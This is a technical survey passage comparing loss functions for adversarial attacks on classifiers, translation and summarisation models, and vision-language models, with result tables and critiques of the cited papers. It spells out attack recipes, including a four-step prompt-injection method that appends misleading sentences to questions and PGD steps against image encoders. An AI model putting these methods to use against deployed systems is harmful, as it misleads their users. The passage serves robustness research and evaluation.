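Carlini and Wagner noted that dividing the logits by the temperature, the kind of rescaling that Croce and Hein later used, restores the cross-entropy gradient without a switch to the margin. A month earlier, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had made a standard attack work again by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images. Rescaling isn't reliable, however. It did not make a simple one-step attack work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

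They also compared seven objectives on an undefended network that reads handwritten digits, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. Cross-entropy and the logit hinge both always succeeded, but in their average-case test cross-entropy needed changes about 25 per cent larger. A hinge on the difference between probabilities, instead of logits, succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Cross-entropy did worse partly because the search method added the loss to a penalty on the size of the change. The gradient of the loss grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image to 2⁻¹ near success, so no single weighting of the two terms suited the whole search. PGD with a fixed budget has no such penalty, so this advantage of the margin may disappear.

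The logit margin still depends on scale, since multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the margin by 100. Croce and Hein removed this dependence by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_c − max z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the correct label has a logit of 5 and the other two labels have logits of 3 and 1, the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if all three logits are multiplied by 100.

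They then ran APGD with each loss on 43 classifiers, using 100 iterations and five restarts. For four of these classifiers, the table shows the percentage of images still labelled correctly. Each classifier is named after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Classifier | No attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang (2020), without adversarial training | 94 | 86 | under 1 | under 1 |
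| Atzmon (2019) | 81 | 79 | 40 | 45 |
| Wang (2019), second model | 93 | 68 | 64 | 37 |
| Mądry (2018) | 87 | 45 | 46 | 46 |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have rated Pang's classifier the most robust of the four, although it has almost no robustness. On Wang's classifier, the plain margin failed nearly as badly as cross-entropy, and only DLR revealed the weakness. On Mądry's classifier, which was trained on attacked images, cross-entropy was a slightly more effective attack loss than either alternative.

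Across the 43 classifiers, average accuracy under attack was 54.0 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.5 with the logit margin and 48.5 with DLR. Three classifiers account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the logit margin. On most of the others, the choice of loss changed accuracy by a percentage point or two.

### From one label to a whole answer

A text generator has a margin at every token, including the end-of-text token. Suppose the attacker computes these margins under teacher forcing on the clean answer. With greedy decoding, the output changes exactly when at least one margin turns negative. The model writes the clean answer up to the first negative margin, so until then it has the same context under teacher forcing as in real decoding. At that position it writes a different token.

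After that position, margins have the same weakness as likelihood under teacher forcing. All three margins of "a brown horse" could turn negative because the model prefers "the" at the start, "black" after "a" and "pony" after "a brown". But once it has started with "the", the model might write "the brown horse", which is as good a caption as before. Attackers accept this mismatch between teacher forcing and actual decoding because of the computation needed to avoid it. *Attention Hijacking* (2026), which concerns targeted attacks, points out that an exact gradient would have to pass through the model's own token-by-token decoding, which would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

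Yes-or-no questions avoid most of the difficulty. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes" for questions about images, and takes the answer from the sign of the difference. Only one answer is right, so pushing the difference past zero turns a correct answer into a wrong one, as it would for a classifier.

Vanishing gradients are only partly a problem for attacks on text-generating models. In a long answer, the model is usually unsure of a few tokens, and these keep the total gradient from vanishing. The likelihood attack then doesn't stall, but it gives little weight to the tokens the model is confident about. A one-word answer with a probability close to 1 can stall the attack completely, so a margin loss should help most with such answers.

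The strongest form of the DLR attack would be hard to apply to text. Croce and Hein ran a separate targeted attack towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. On photographs, this beat the untargeted version for 35 of 36 classifiers and lowered one classifier's accuracy from 48.4 to 35.9 per cent. With nine wrong tokens to target at each of ten positions, an attacker would have about 3.5 billion combinations to try.

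### Seq2Sick

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, applied a hinge to models that translate and summarise text. They considered an ordinary untargeted attack too easy, because a change to one unimportant word such as "the" would count as success. Their non-overlapping attack instead requires the new output to differ from the clean output at every position. It minimises

Σₜ max(−κ, z_c,t − max z_j,t)

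where c is the clean token at position t and j runs over all the others. This is the hinge above with its sign reversed, summed over the answer. The hinge suits the goal well, since one surviving word makes the attack fail and further effort on a changed word gains nothing.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues first tried changing the input's word vectors freely and then replacing each with the nearest real word's vector. This failed on all 100 sentences when the attack was meant to put chosen keywords into the output, so they instead returned every vector to a real word's after each gradient step. A group lasso, which penalizes the size of the change to each word's vector, sets most of the changes to exactly zero. A second penalty keeps the vectors near those of real words during the search.

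| Task and dataset | Average input length (words) | Average words changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Gigaword | 30.1 | 2.17 | 86.0 |
| Summarisation, DUC2003 | 35.5 | 2.90 | 85.2 |
| Summarisation, DUC2004 | 35.6 | 2.50 | 84.2 |
| English–German translation, Multi30k | 11.5 | 3.5 | 89.4 |

These results are mainly of historical interest because the attacks targeted a kind of recurrent network that transformers have largely replaced. When the same researchers attacked a transformer, the success rate for inserting one keyword was 17 per cent lower.

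A high success rate on this test is also weak evidence of damage to the summaries. Adding "the" to the front of "floods on yangtze river continue" would move every word by one place, so no word would match the original at the same position. One of the published successes turned that summary into "flooding in water recedes in river", which is garbled but replaces "floods" with "flooding" and keeps "river" in a new place. In another, "milosevic orders army back to barracks" became "nato may not attack kosovo". The article also reported that Milosevic might avoid an attack by the alliance, so the new summary is arguably correct.

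Some edits changed what the correct output should be. The attack changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water", and the new translation began with "Kinder", German for "children". To check that meaning survived, Cheng, Yi and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 altered sentences and found a different sentiment in only 2.2 per cent. This check can miss changes in meaning, because a neutral sentence can come to mean something completely different and still be neutral.

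Experiments on medical images also found that changing most tokens need not make answers wrong, though the tokens there are codes for parts of the input image, not words of the output. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), an attack with a budget of 2/255 changed about 98 per cent of the codes, but most answers about the images stayed right. Larger budgets barely raised the share of changed codes. The answers failed once the new codes were far enough from the old ones, and a count of changed tokens doesn't measure that distance.

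### When the model samples its answers

A hinge loss with κ = 0 reaches its minimum as soon as a rival token's score equals the clean token's. If the clean token "brown" has a probability of 0.40 and "black" has 0.41, greedy decoding produces "black", but sampling still produces "brown" 40 per cent of the time. A larger κ lowers that chance. When a rival's score is κ higher, the clean token's probability at a temperature of 1 is at most 1/(1 + e^κ), which is 27 per cent for κ = 1 and under 5 per cent for κ = 3. The likelihood loss needs no such setting, because minimising it keeps lowering the clean token's probability after the top token has changed.

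In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on classifiers with a random component, attacks using cross-entropy left accuracy 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points lower than attacks using DLR, a margin loss. They explained that cross-entropy minimises confidence in the correct label, which helps when a single misclassification is not enough.

Beam search keeps several candidate texts and compares their total probabilities, so a token that is no longer the most probable at its position can still appear in the output.

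### Comparisons on models that write text

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, came closest to a direct comparison. They attacked three models that write about images, using PGD and APGD with a cross-entropy loss and a Carlini and Wagner attack with a margin loss. Each model captioned photographs from COCO, and a caption counted as correct if the most similar human caption in the test belonged to the same photograph. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 36.6 per cent on clean images to 13.1 per cent after PGD and 33.0 per cent after the margin attack. InstructBLIP's fell from 37.8 per cent to 1.9 per cent after PGD and 27.4 per cent after the margin attack.

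The margin attack looks far weaker, but it was also more tightly constrained. PGD could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, while the margin attack was penalized for the total size of its change, which remained imperceptible even at the attack's strongest setting. Both attacks also computed their losses from the image encoder's similarity scores, not from the logits of the model that writes the text. A fairer test would repeat Schlarmann and Hein's attack on OpenFlamingo, with the same 500 iterations of APGD at 1/255, and change only the loss.

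Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, compared the keyword version of Seq2Sick with their own attack, which uses cross-entropy. Each attack had to insert the word for "war" into translations. The cross-entropy attack succeeded on 99.3 per cent of sentences into French, against 86.7 for Seq2Sick, and on 83.8 per cent into German, against 27.4. These results are only weak evidence against the hinge loss, because the attacks also differed in how they measured similarity between words and how they returned to real words after each step. The cross-entropy attack also used a logit margin to choose the position where the keyword was easiest to insert.

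An attack's name does not reliably indicate its loss. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) lists a "Carlini & Wagner" attack that uses the distance between the encoded clean and altered images, with no margin. As printed, the algorithm minimizes that distance, which would leave the image unchanged, so the sign is presumably a misprint. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) uses a margin loss alongside PGD, but on models that choose from a fixed list of labels.

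## What changes when the loss uses the whole output distribution?

At each position of the answer, a likelihood loss depends on the probability of one token and a margin loss on the logits of two. An attacker can instead use the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, either by moving the distribution away from its clean values or by spreading it over as many tokens as possible. A loss that moves the distribution away has zero gradient at the clean input, and its most convenient version can grow without limit while the model keeps outputting the same token. Spreading the distribution can also succeed completely without changing the most likely token.

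### Divergence and entropy for one token

Let p be the model's next-token probabilities on the clean input and q its probabilities on the attacked input. The attacker can maximise any of four quantities:

- Forward KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ)
- Reverse KL divergence: KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ/pⱼ)
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q
- Entropy: H(q) = −Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ

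Forward KL is large when a token that used to be likely becomes rare. Reverse KL is large when the model favours tokens that used to be improbable. The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the clean and attacked distributions equally, and the entropy does not involve the clean distribution.

Forward KL is closely related to likelihood. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p‖q) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ − H(p)

The attack cannot change H(p), so maximising forward KL is the same as maximising the cross-entropy against the clean probabilities. The likelihood loss on the clean answer is the special case in which p puts all its weight on one token. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the attacked logit of token j is qⱼ − pⱼ. Suppose the clean model gives "horse" a probability of 0.6 and "pony" 0.3. A likelihood attack on "horse" raises the logit of "pony" from the first step. A forward KL attack lowers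 both logits once both words have fallen below their clean probabilities, which is useful when either word would be a correct answer.

Reverse KL splits similarly, into −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ − H(q). The second term is the negative entropy of the attacked distribution, so maximising it makes the model more certain, whereas maximising entropy makes it less certain.

### An example with three words

Suppose a captioning model has written "a brown" and the probabilities it gives for the next word are 0.7 for "horse", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cow". The table compares three attacks, using natural logarithms.

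| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "horse" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.099 |
| Probability of "cow" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Entropy | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| NLL of "horse" | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.20 | 0.11 |

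An attacker who maximises entropy would choose A, but only B changes the most likely word. With greedy decoding, the model still outputs "horse" at this position under A. If the model samples its words, A raises the chance of a word other than "horse" from 30 to 60 per cent, and B raises it to 70.

Forward KL ranks A and B in the correct order, but it ranks C above both, even though C makes "horse" more probable than it was before the attack. Nearly all of C's score comes from "cow", whose probability fell by a factor of 100. Reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and the likelihood loss all rank B first.

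None of these losses depends on what the words mean, so their values would be the same if "dog" were replaced with "pony" and B's caption were still correct.

### How high each loss can go

Forward KL grows without limit as the attacked probability of any token approaches zero, even one the model would not have output. In the example, an attack could keep lowering the probability of "cow" towards zero while "horse" remains the most likely token, so no value of forward KL guarantees a changed output.

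Reverse KL has no general upper limit either, but for a fixed clean distribution it cannot exceed minus the log of the smallest clean probability. In the example that limit is 2.30, which the attacker reaches only by moving all the probability to "cow". The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, which it reaches when the two distributions have no token in common. With the clean probabilities above, a reverse KL over 0.64 or a Jensen-Shannon divergence over 0.15 guarantees that "horse" has lost first place.

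The upper bound on Jensen-Shannon divergence also acts partly like a hinge. When the attacked distribution barely overlaps with the clean one, the gradient at that position fades, and other positions determine the next step. Forward KL instead keeps pushing down a token that the attack has already suppressed, with a weight close to the token's clean probability.

Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and its maximum is the natural log of the vocabulary size, or about 10.8 for 50,000 tokens. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) divides an entropy over the vocabulary by this maximum to scale it from 0 to 1. At the maximum, the clean token is as likely as every other token, so an attack can maximize entropy without making any other token more likely than the clean one. When only two words are plausible,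 the entropy gradient disappears at a 50–50 split, just before the output would change.

Entropy has an advantage over likelihood on tokens the model is fairly sure of. If a token has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the rest, the entropy loss gives the first token's logit a gradient of magnitude 0.045, compared with 0.01 under likelihood. At 0.90, the magnitudes are 0.20 and 0.10. Both gradients still shrink to zero as the probability approaches 1.

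### From one token to a whole answer

The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is a sum over positions, by a chain rule like the one for likelihood:

KL(texts) = Σₜ E[KL at position t, given y₁ … yₜ₋₁]

For forward KL, the average E is over the openings the model would write for the clean input. Suppose the forward KL is 0.37 at the first position, as in attack B, and at the second position it is 0.1 after "horse", 0.5 after "dog" and 1.0 after "cow". The clean probabilities of those words are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the total for the two positions is 0.37 + (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1.0) = 0.64.

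An attacker can't average over every possible opening of a long answer. An approximation that takes little compute uses only the clean answer under teacher forcing. This gives 0.37 + 0.1 = 0.47 and misses what happens after "dog" and "cow". Sampling several clean answers gives a better estimate. Either way, the attacker generates the texts once and reuses them at every step, because the attack does not change what the model writes for the clean input.

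Reverse KL and entropy are harder to compute for whole answers because they average over the openings that the attacked model would write. Those openings change with the input, so the attacker has to generate new texts during the attack, and an exact gradient must also account for how each change to the input affects which openings appear. But these losses score the later words in the context that the model would actually have produced, which removes the mismatch that teacher forcing causes. An attacker can avoid generating new texts by computing the losses on the clean answer, but the mismatch then remains.

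The Jensen-Shannon divergence between whole texts does not split into a sum over positions in this way. It is at most log 2 (about 0.69) however long the answer is, whereas a sum of per-token values over ten positions can reach 6.9. The per-token sum is easy to compute and is a reasonable loss, but it does not equal the divergence between whole texts.

### Why a divergence attack cannot start at the clean input

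Every divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. At the clean input q equals p, so the loss is at its minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. The forward KL formula shows this, since qⱼ − pⱼ is zero for every token. With exact arithmetic, PGD starting from the clean image would therefore never leave it. In practice, rounding may leave tiny nonzero entries in the gradient, but their signs are noise.

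If a loss has zero gradient at the clean input, the attack usually starts from a random point within the perturbation budget instead. Losses based on likelihood, margins or entropy generally don't need a random start, because their gradients at the clean input are usually nonzero.

A random start lets the attack begin, but it also influences the attack's direction. Forward KL increases with any move away from the clean distribution, so each step tends to extend the change already made. If the random start makes "horse" slightly more probable, the derivative for "horse" is positive and the next step tends to raise its probability further, towards an outcome like attack C. The likelihood loss on "horse" avoids this problem because its derivative always favours lowering the word's probability. An attacker using forward KL should therefore run several random starts, or take the first few steps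 with the likelihood loss.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, worked out what remains when the first-order term is zero. For a small change δ in the input vector,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log p(y | x) ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ over the model's possible outputs y. It measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction of change in the input. The first-order term is zero because it is the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1.

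Because the leading term is quadratic, doubling a small change quadruples the divergence. In the three-word example, lowering the logit of "horse" by 0.1 raises forward KL by only 0.001, and lowering the logit by 0.2 raises forward KL by 0.004. The same two changes raise the NLL of "horse" by 0.03 and 0.06. The small KL gradient harms PGD only if rounding error obscures it, which is most likely close to the clean input.

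Forward and reverse KL have the same quadratic term, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence has a quarter of it. All three therefore give PGD nearly the same gradient signs in the first steps after a random start. The choice between them matters only once the attack has moved the probabilities far from their original values.

### Two attacks derived from KL

Zhang and colleagues started from KL divergence in two attacks on question-answering language models, but neither attack computes it on the target model. *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents the earlier attack, which aims to find a text x′ that maximises the KL divergence between the answers to the clean question x and the answers to x′. They wanted the attack never to query the target model, so they had to replace the divergence with something they could calculate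 from the text alone.

Their replacement depends on an assumption about answers. They represent each question and each answer as a vector, and assume that the possible answers to a question follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the question's own vector, with a covariance matrix Σ that is the same for every question. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is

½ (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − x)

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to changes in directions where the distribution is narrow. Under the assumption, the attacker maximises the divergence by moving the question's vector as far as possible, as measured by this distance. The calculation is correct for continuous Gaussians.

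It does not carry over to text, which is discrete. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real outputs are discrete and that they cannot confirm their assumptions for a model whose internals they can't see. The continuous KL can be very different from the real divergence. For example, a model might have only two possible answers, at positions 0 and 1 on a line, with probabilities proportional to a Gaussian density with variance 1 centred on the question's position. Moving the question from −10 to −20 gives a continuous KL of 50, but the real divergence between the two-answer distributions is about 0.00025, because the answer at 0 is almost certain both before and after the move. Moving the question from 0.4 to 0.6 changes which answer is more likely, but gives a continuous KL of only 0.02.

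The same difficulty arises with ordinary questions. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" have different vectors but should have nearly the same answers. Changing one digit in an arithmetic problem barely moves the vector but can change the whole answer.

A second step in the derivation fails even if the Gaussian assumption holds. Zhang and colleagues restrict x′ to length 1 because its distance from x could otherwise grow without limit. They then treat the problem as equivalent to finding the shortest x′ whose squared Mahalanobis distance from x is at most 1, but the two problems have different solutions. If Σ is the identity matrix, the unit vector farthest from x points in the opposite direction to x, while the shortest vector within a distance of 1 points in the same direction as x, or is zero if x is short enough.

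The attack itself has little to do with either formula. It works in four steps:

1. Take the first subject, verb and object in the question. Keep the subject and replace the verb or object with a close synonym.
2. Add a random number between 10 and 100, and have GPT-4 Turbo write a sentence from these words.
3. Repeat until the cosine similarity between the vectors of the new sentence and the question is within 0.05 of 0.5. The vectors come from BERT, a separate public model.
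4. Append the sentence to the question.

The similarity test compares the question with the new sentence alone, not with the combined prompt that the target model receives. The target similarity of 0.5 came from experiment. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the attack was weaker at similarities above or below 0.5. If distance from the question explained the damage, then in the simple case of unit vectors and equal variances, the attack should have kept getting stronger as similarity fell.

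The later, target-driven attack replaces the Gaussian assumption with the quadratic approximation, which is an improvement because the approximation also holds for discrete outputs when the input vector changes slightly. But the attack does not keep the change small, and it never measures the target model's Fisher matrix. It estimates the inverse of that matrix, Σ, from the differences between the clean vectors and its own attack vectors, alternating between updating the attack vectors and updating Σ. The calculation therefore uses no information about the target model. The attack also uses the same faulty conversion to a shortest-vector problem.

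After finding a vector, the attack chooses the nearest text from a list of candidates. One version of the attack builds the candidates by replacing the subject, verb and object with synonyms. The other adds a misleading sentence, written by an assistant model, before the question. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two versions of GPT-4 Turbo on 300 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Goal-guided: clean | Goal-guided: attacked | Target-driven: clean | Target-driven: synonyms | Target-driven: misleading sentence |
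|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.10 | 43.32 | 85.34 | 47.63 | 57.48 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 71.94 | 24.03 | 96.71 | 40.19 | 30.19 |
| MATH | 44.64 | 32.83 | 98.33 | 71.20 | 26.95 |
| Web-based QA | 54.61 | 34.70 | 78.67 | 41.46 | 30.60 |

Several details make these large drops in accuracy hard to trust. The clean accuracy on MATH is 44.64 per cent in one paper and 98.33 in the other, for two versions of the same model. In the target-driven paper, each of the five tested models has the same accuracy after the misleading sentence, to two decimal places, on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, an unrelated dataset, which suggests a copying error. Some success rates also contradict the accuracies beside them. By the paper's formula, the fall from 98.33 to 26.95 on MATH is a success rate of 73 per cent, but the paper reports 36.80.

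The added sentences may also change the right answer. If a problem says that Anna bought 12 apples and asks how many she has, the goal-guided recipe could add "Anna purchased 37 apples." A model that answers 49 has read the new problem correctly, but the test would count the model as fooled.

The goal-guided recipe seems to beat simpler versions of itself. On GSM8K, it succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47.60 per cent of the questions the model had answered correctly, compared with 29.18 per cent when the position of the added text was random and 18.33 per cent when the replaced sentence parts were random. These results are evidence for the recipe, but not for KL as a loss. Both papers also attacked Llama 2, whose weights are public, so Zhang and colleagues could have computed the real divergence there and checked whether the model more often answered wrongly on questions with a higher divergence.

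### A KL objective for image generators

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, used reverse KL to choose typing errors in prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Because the probability of an image is not available, they estimated the divergence from sample images and CLIP's score for how well an image matches a text. Like reverse KL, their objective combines a mismatch with the original prompt and a negative entropy that rewards less varied images. They tried two substitutes for the entropy part. The one based on the match between the images and the altered prompt worked about as poorly as random errors. They had warned that an attack could increase this version of the objective by disturbing CLIP's encoding of the text without changing the images much. The other substitute did much better,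 but two statistical comparisons between samples of images generated from the original and altered prompts gave the best results overall.

### Attacks that raise the model's uncertainty

Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack known as MIE in *Non-targeted Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Maximizing Information Entropy*. *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes MIE as an attack that builds on PGD, requires full access to the model, and raises three kinds of entropy at every step of an image description.

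The first is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The second is the entropy of the model's attention. At each layer, a transformer gives every earlier position, including the parts of the image, a weight for how much it contributes to the current computation. These weights are positive and sum to 1, so they have an entropy. Raising it makes the model draw on all positions more evenly instead of concentrating on the relevant part of the image. The third is the entropy of the hidden states, the vectors passed between layers. Their entries can be negative and don't sum to 1, so an attacker must first convert them into a distribution, for instance with a softmax.

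Combining the three entropies could help where one of them fails. If the model is almost certain of its next word, the output entropy has almost no gradient, but the attention weights may still be easy to spread. The combination also makes the attack harder to interpret, because it is unclear which entropy caused a success. In their own tests, He and colleagues found MIE slightly more damaging to captions than a plain PGD attack.

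In *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2026) used only the entropy of the answer's first token as the loss. They altered a screenshot of the BBC home page for 50 iterations to raise the average entropy across four small open models. They computed the entropy from only the 50 highest logits, which lowers its maximum from the log of the vocabulary size to log 50, about 3.9. Using the whole vocabulary made the optimisation unstable, and keeping only five logits made the attack transfer less well. A fixed number of logits also puts models with different vocabularies on the same scale.

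With pixel changes limited to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 2.5/255, Hoscilowicz and Janicki's best setting raised the entropy to 2.3 times its value on the clean image or on an image with random noise, whichever was higher. With no effective limit on the pixels, the ratio was 5.1. PGD can therefore raise the surrogate loss, but these ratios don't measure how often the models' descriptions became wrong. The paper reported those errors only as examples and categories for the four models.

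Those categories suggest that more entropy is not always better for an attacker. The highest entropy usually made the text collapse into repetition, which any reader would notice. Smaller increases came with fluent descriptions of things not in the image, and with descriptions that were only partly wrong. An attacker who wants a believable wrong answer may therefore do better to stop early, or to use a loss such as reverse KL that rewards certainty in an unlikely word.

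The attack transferred poorly at small budgets. For open models left out of the optimisation, the average entropy ratio was about 1.1 at a budget of 0.01, barely above the baseline. At the same budget, all seven of the tested commercial models described the web page correctly. With unlimited pixel changes, GPT-5.1 described the image as a dramatic moment in a football match, and Gemini 3.0 called it corrupted static or noise. Hoscilowicz and Janicki counted Gemini's answer as a failed attack, which is fair because the image was mostly noise by then.

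## Can the attacker disturb internal representations instead of the text?

In most models that write about images, a vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projection layer converts these vectors into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them along with the prompt, without ever receiving the pixels. An attacker can ignore the text and push the encoder's vectors away from their values for the clean image, expecting this to make the language model write something wrong.

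Attacks on internal representations ruin the output of undefended models and usually need much less computation than attacks that use gradients through the whole model. They are a less reliable test of robustness, because a model can withstand them and still fail when the attacker also uses the language model's gradient.

### The loss and its steps

Let f(x) be the encoder's output for the clean image x. The attacker usually maximises one of two losses:

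- Squared distance: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²
- Negative cosine similarity: −cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors. If the clean vector is (3, 4), an attack that doubles it to (6, 8) produces a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine at 1. An attack that rotates it to (4, 3) produces a squared distance of only 2 and lowers the cosine to 0.96.

The attack has four steps:

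1. Run the encoder on the clean image and store its vectors.
2. Add a tiny amount of random noise to the image.
3. Take a PGD step to raise the loss, backpropagating through the encoder alone.
4. Repeat step 3 for a fixed number of iterations.

The noise is necessary because both losses, like the divergences between output distributions, have zero gradient at the clean image. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* uses Gaussian noise with a scale of 10⁻⁶ on pixel values between 0 and 1. That is enough in 32-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding would erase most of the noise.

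The gradient is very small near the clean image, but this doesn't slow an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. The paper's text describes sign steps, but its pseudocode multiplies the raw gradient by the step size, so an attack that followed the pseudocode would barely change the image at first.

The loss uses the stored vectors instead of a reference answer, so the attacker needs no labels. The prompt enters the model only after the encoder has finished, so the same altered image can be used against captioning and any question. The attacker doesn't need to run the language model, which holds most of the parameters, until it is time to check the result.

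### What the attacker saves

*Breaking the weakest link* tested this attack on four open models, with squared distance as the loss. It altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs for 50 iterations each and asked every model for a one-sentence description before and after. A separate language model, Granite-4.0-micro, judged whether the two descriptions differed in their main idea, object or action. The targeted version moved the encoder's output towards that of another photograph, chosen at random. The table gives success rates at a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

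| Model | Encoder's share of parameters (%) | Untargeted success (%) | Targeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18 | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14 | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6 | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10 | 93.0 | 2.0 |

The untargeted success rates are very high, but the perturbation budget is also large. Schlarmann and Hein ruined OpenFlamingo's captions with a perturbation of only 1/255. The experiment also had no control with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how often the judge labels two descriptions as different without an attack.

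Attacking the encoder alone cut memory use on one 80 GB graphics card from 44–47 per cent to 13–16 per cent. For Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The paper doesn't report whether these timed runs were targeted or untargeted, or which loss the full-model attack used. Failure after 20 minutes would be surprising for an untargeted attack, since Schlarmann and Hein roughly halved OpenFlamingo's caption score in ten iterations. The timings are therefore weak evidence of how long an untargeted attack takes.

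Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a more informative comparison in *VEAttack*, using LLaVA-1.5, which reads images through CLIP. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity of the patch vectors. They compared it with a likelihood attack through the whole model, an ensemble of such attacks that tries several reference answers, and VT-Attack, an earlier encoder attack. The scores are CIDEr for COCO captions and accuracy for TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the images.

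| Attack | Part attacked | COCO score | Hours | TextVQA score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| APGD on likelihood | Whole model | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble | Whole model | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VT-Attack | Encoder | 12.2 | 65.0 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255 | Encoder | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

VEAttack damaged captions more than the single likelihood attack did and took a third of the time. VT-Attack was slow because it ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 100. Mei and colleagues estimated the hours for the whole-model attacks from smaller samples, so those figures are approximate.

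The ensemble was still the strongest attack on both tasks. It reduced accuracy on TextVQA to zero, while VEAttack, the encoder attack, left about a quarter of the original accuracy. So even on an undefended model, an attacker with more time could cause errors that VEAttack did not.

### Which vectors to move

CLIP also outputs a class token, a single vector that summarises the image. Image classifiers use it, but LLaVA uses only the patch vectors. When Mei and colleagues attacked the class token alone at 2/255, LLaVA's COCO score fell to 43.6. Attacking the patch vectors alone lowered it to 10.8. Attacking both lowered it only to 22.0, because the attack was then partly optimised to change a vector the language model never receives.

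They also derived a bound for the case where both attacks disturb their own targets equally. The attack on the class token then changes the projected image vectors by at most about 3/√n times as much as the direct attack, where n is the number of patches. For 256 patches, the ratio is at most about 0.19.

The choice of distance measure mattered just as much. With the patch vectors as the target and a budget of 2/255, cosine similarity gave a COCO score of 10.8, Euclidean distance 46.9 and KL divergence 70.0. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance can concentrate the change in a few dimensions that the projection layer is insensitive to. KL divergence is an odd choice here because the encoder's vectors are not probability distributions.

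Cosine similarity can mislead if the vectors for all images share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues therefore subtract the average vector of a set of training images before computing the cosine. Their pseudocode starts at the unaltered image, where the exact gradient is zero, so the attack as printed relies on rounding errors to start changing the image.

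They attacked the encoder of PaliGemma, another model that generates text about images, with an average (root-mean-square) pixel change of about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The COCO score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy fell from 76.9 to 41.6 per cent on open-ended questions, but only from 95.9 to 76.0 per cent on yes-or-no questions.

### Features, relations and meaning

VT-Attack, which Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Break the Visual Perception*, adds up three losses:

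- The feature loss is the distance of each patch vector from its own clean value.
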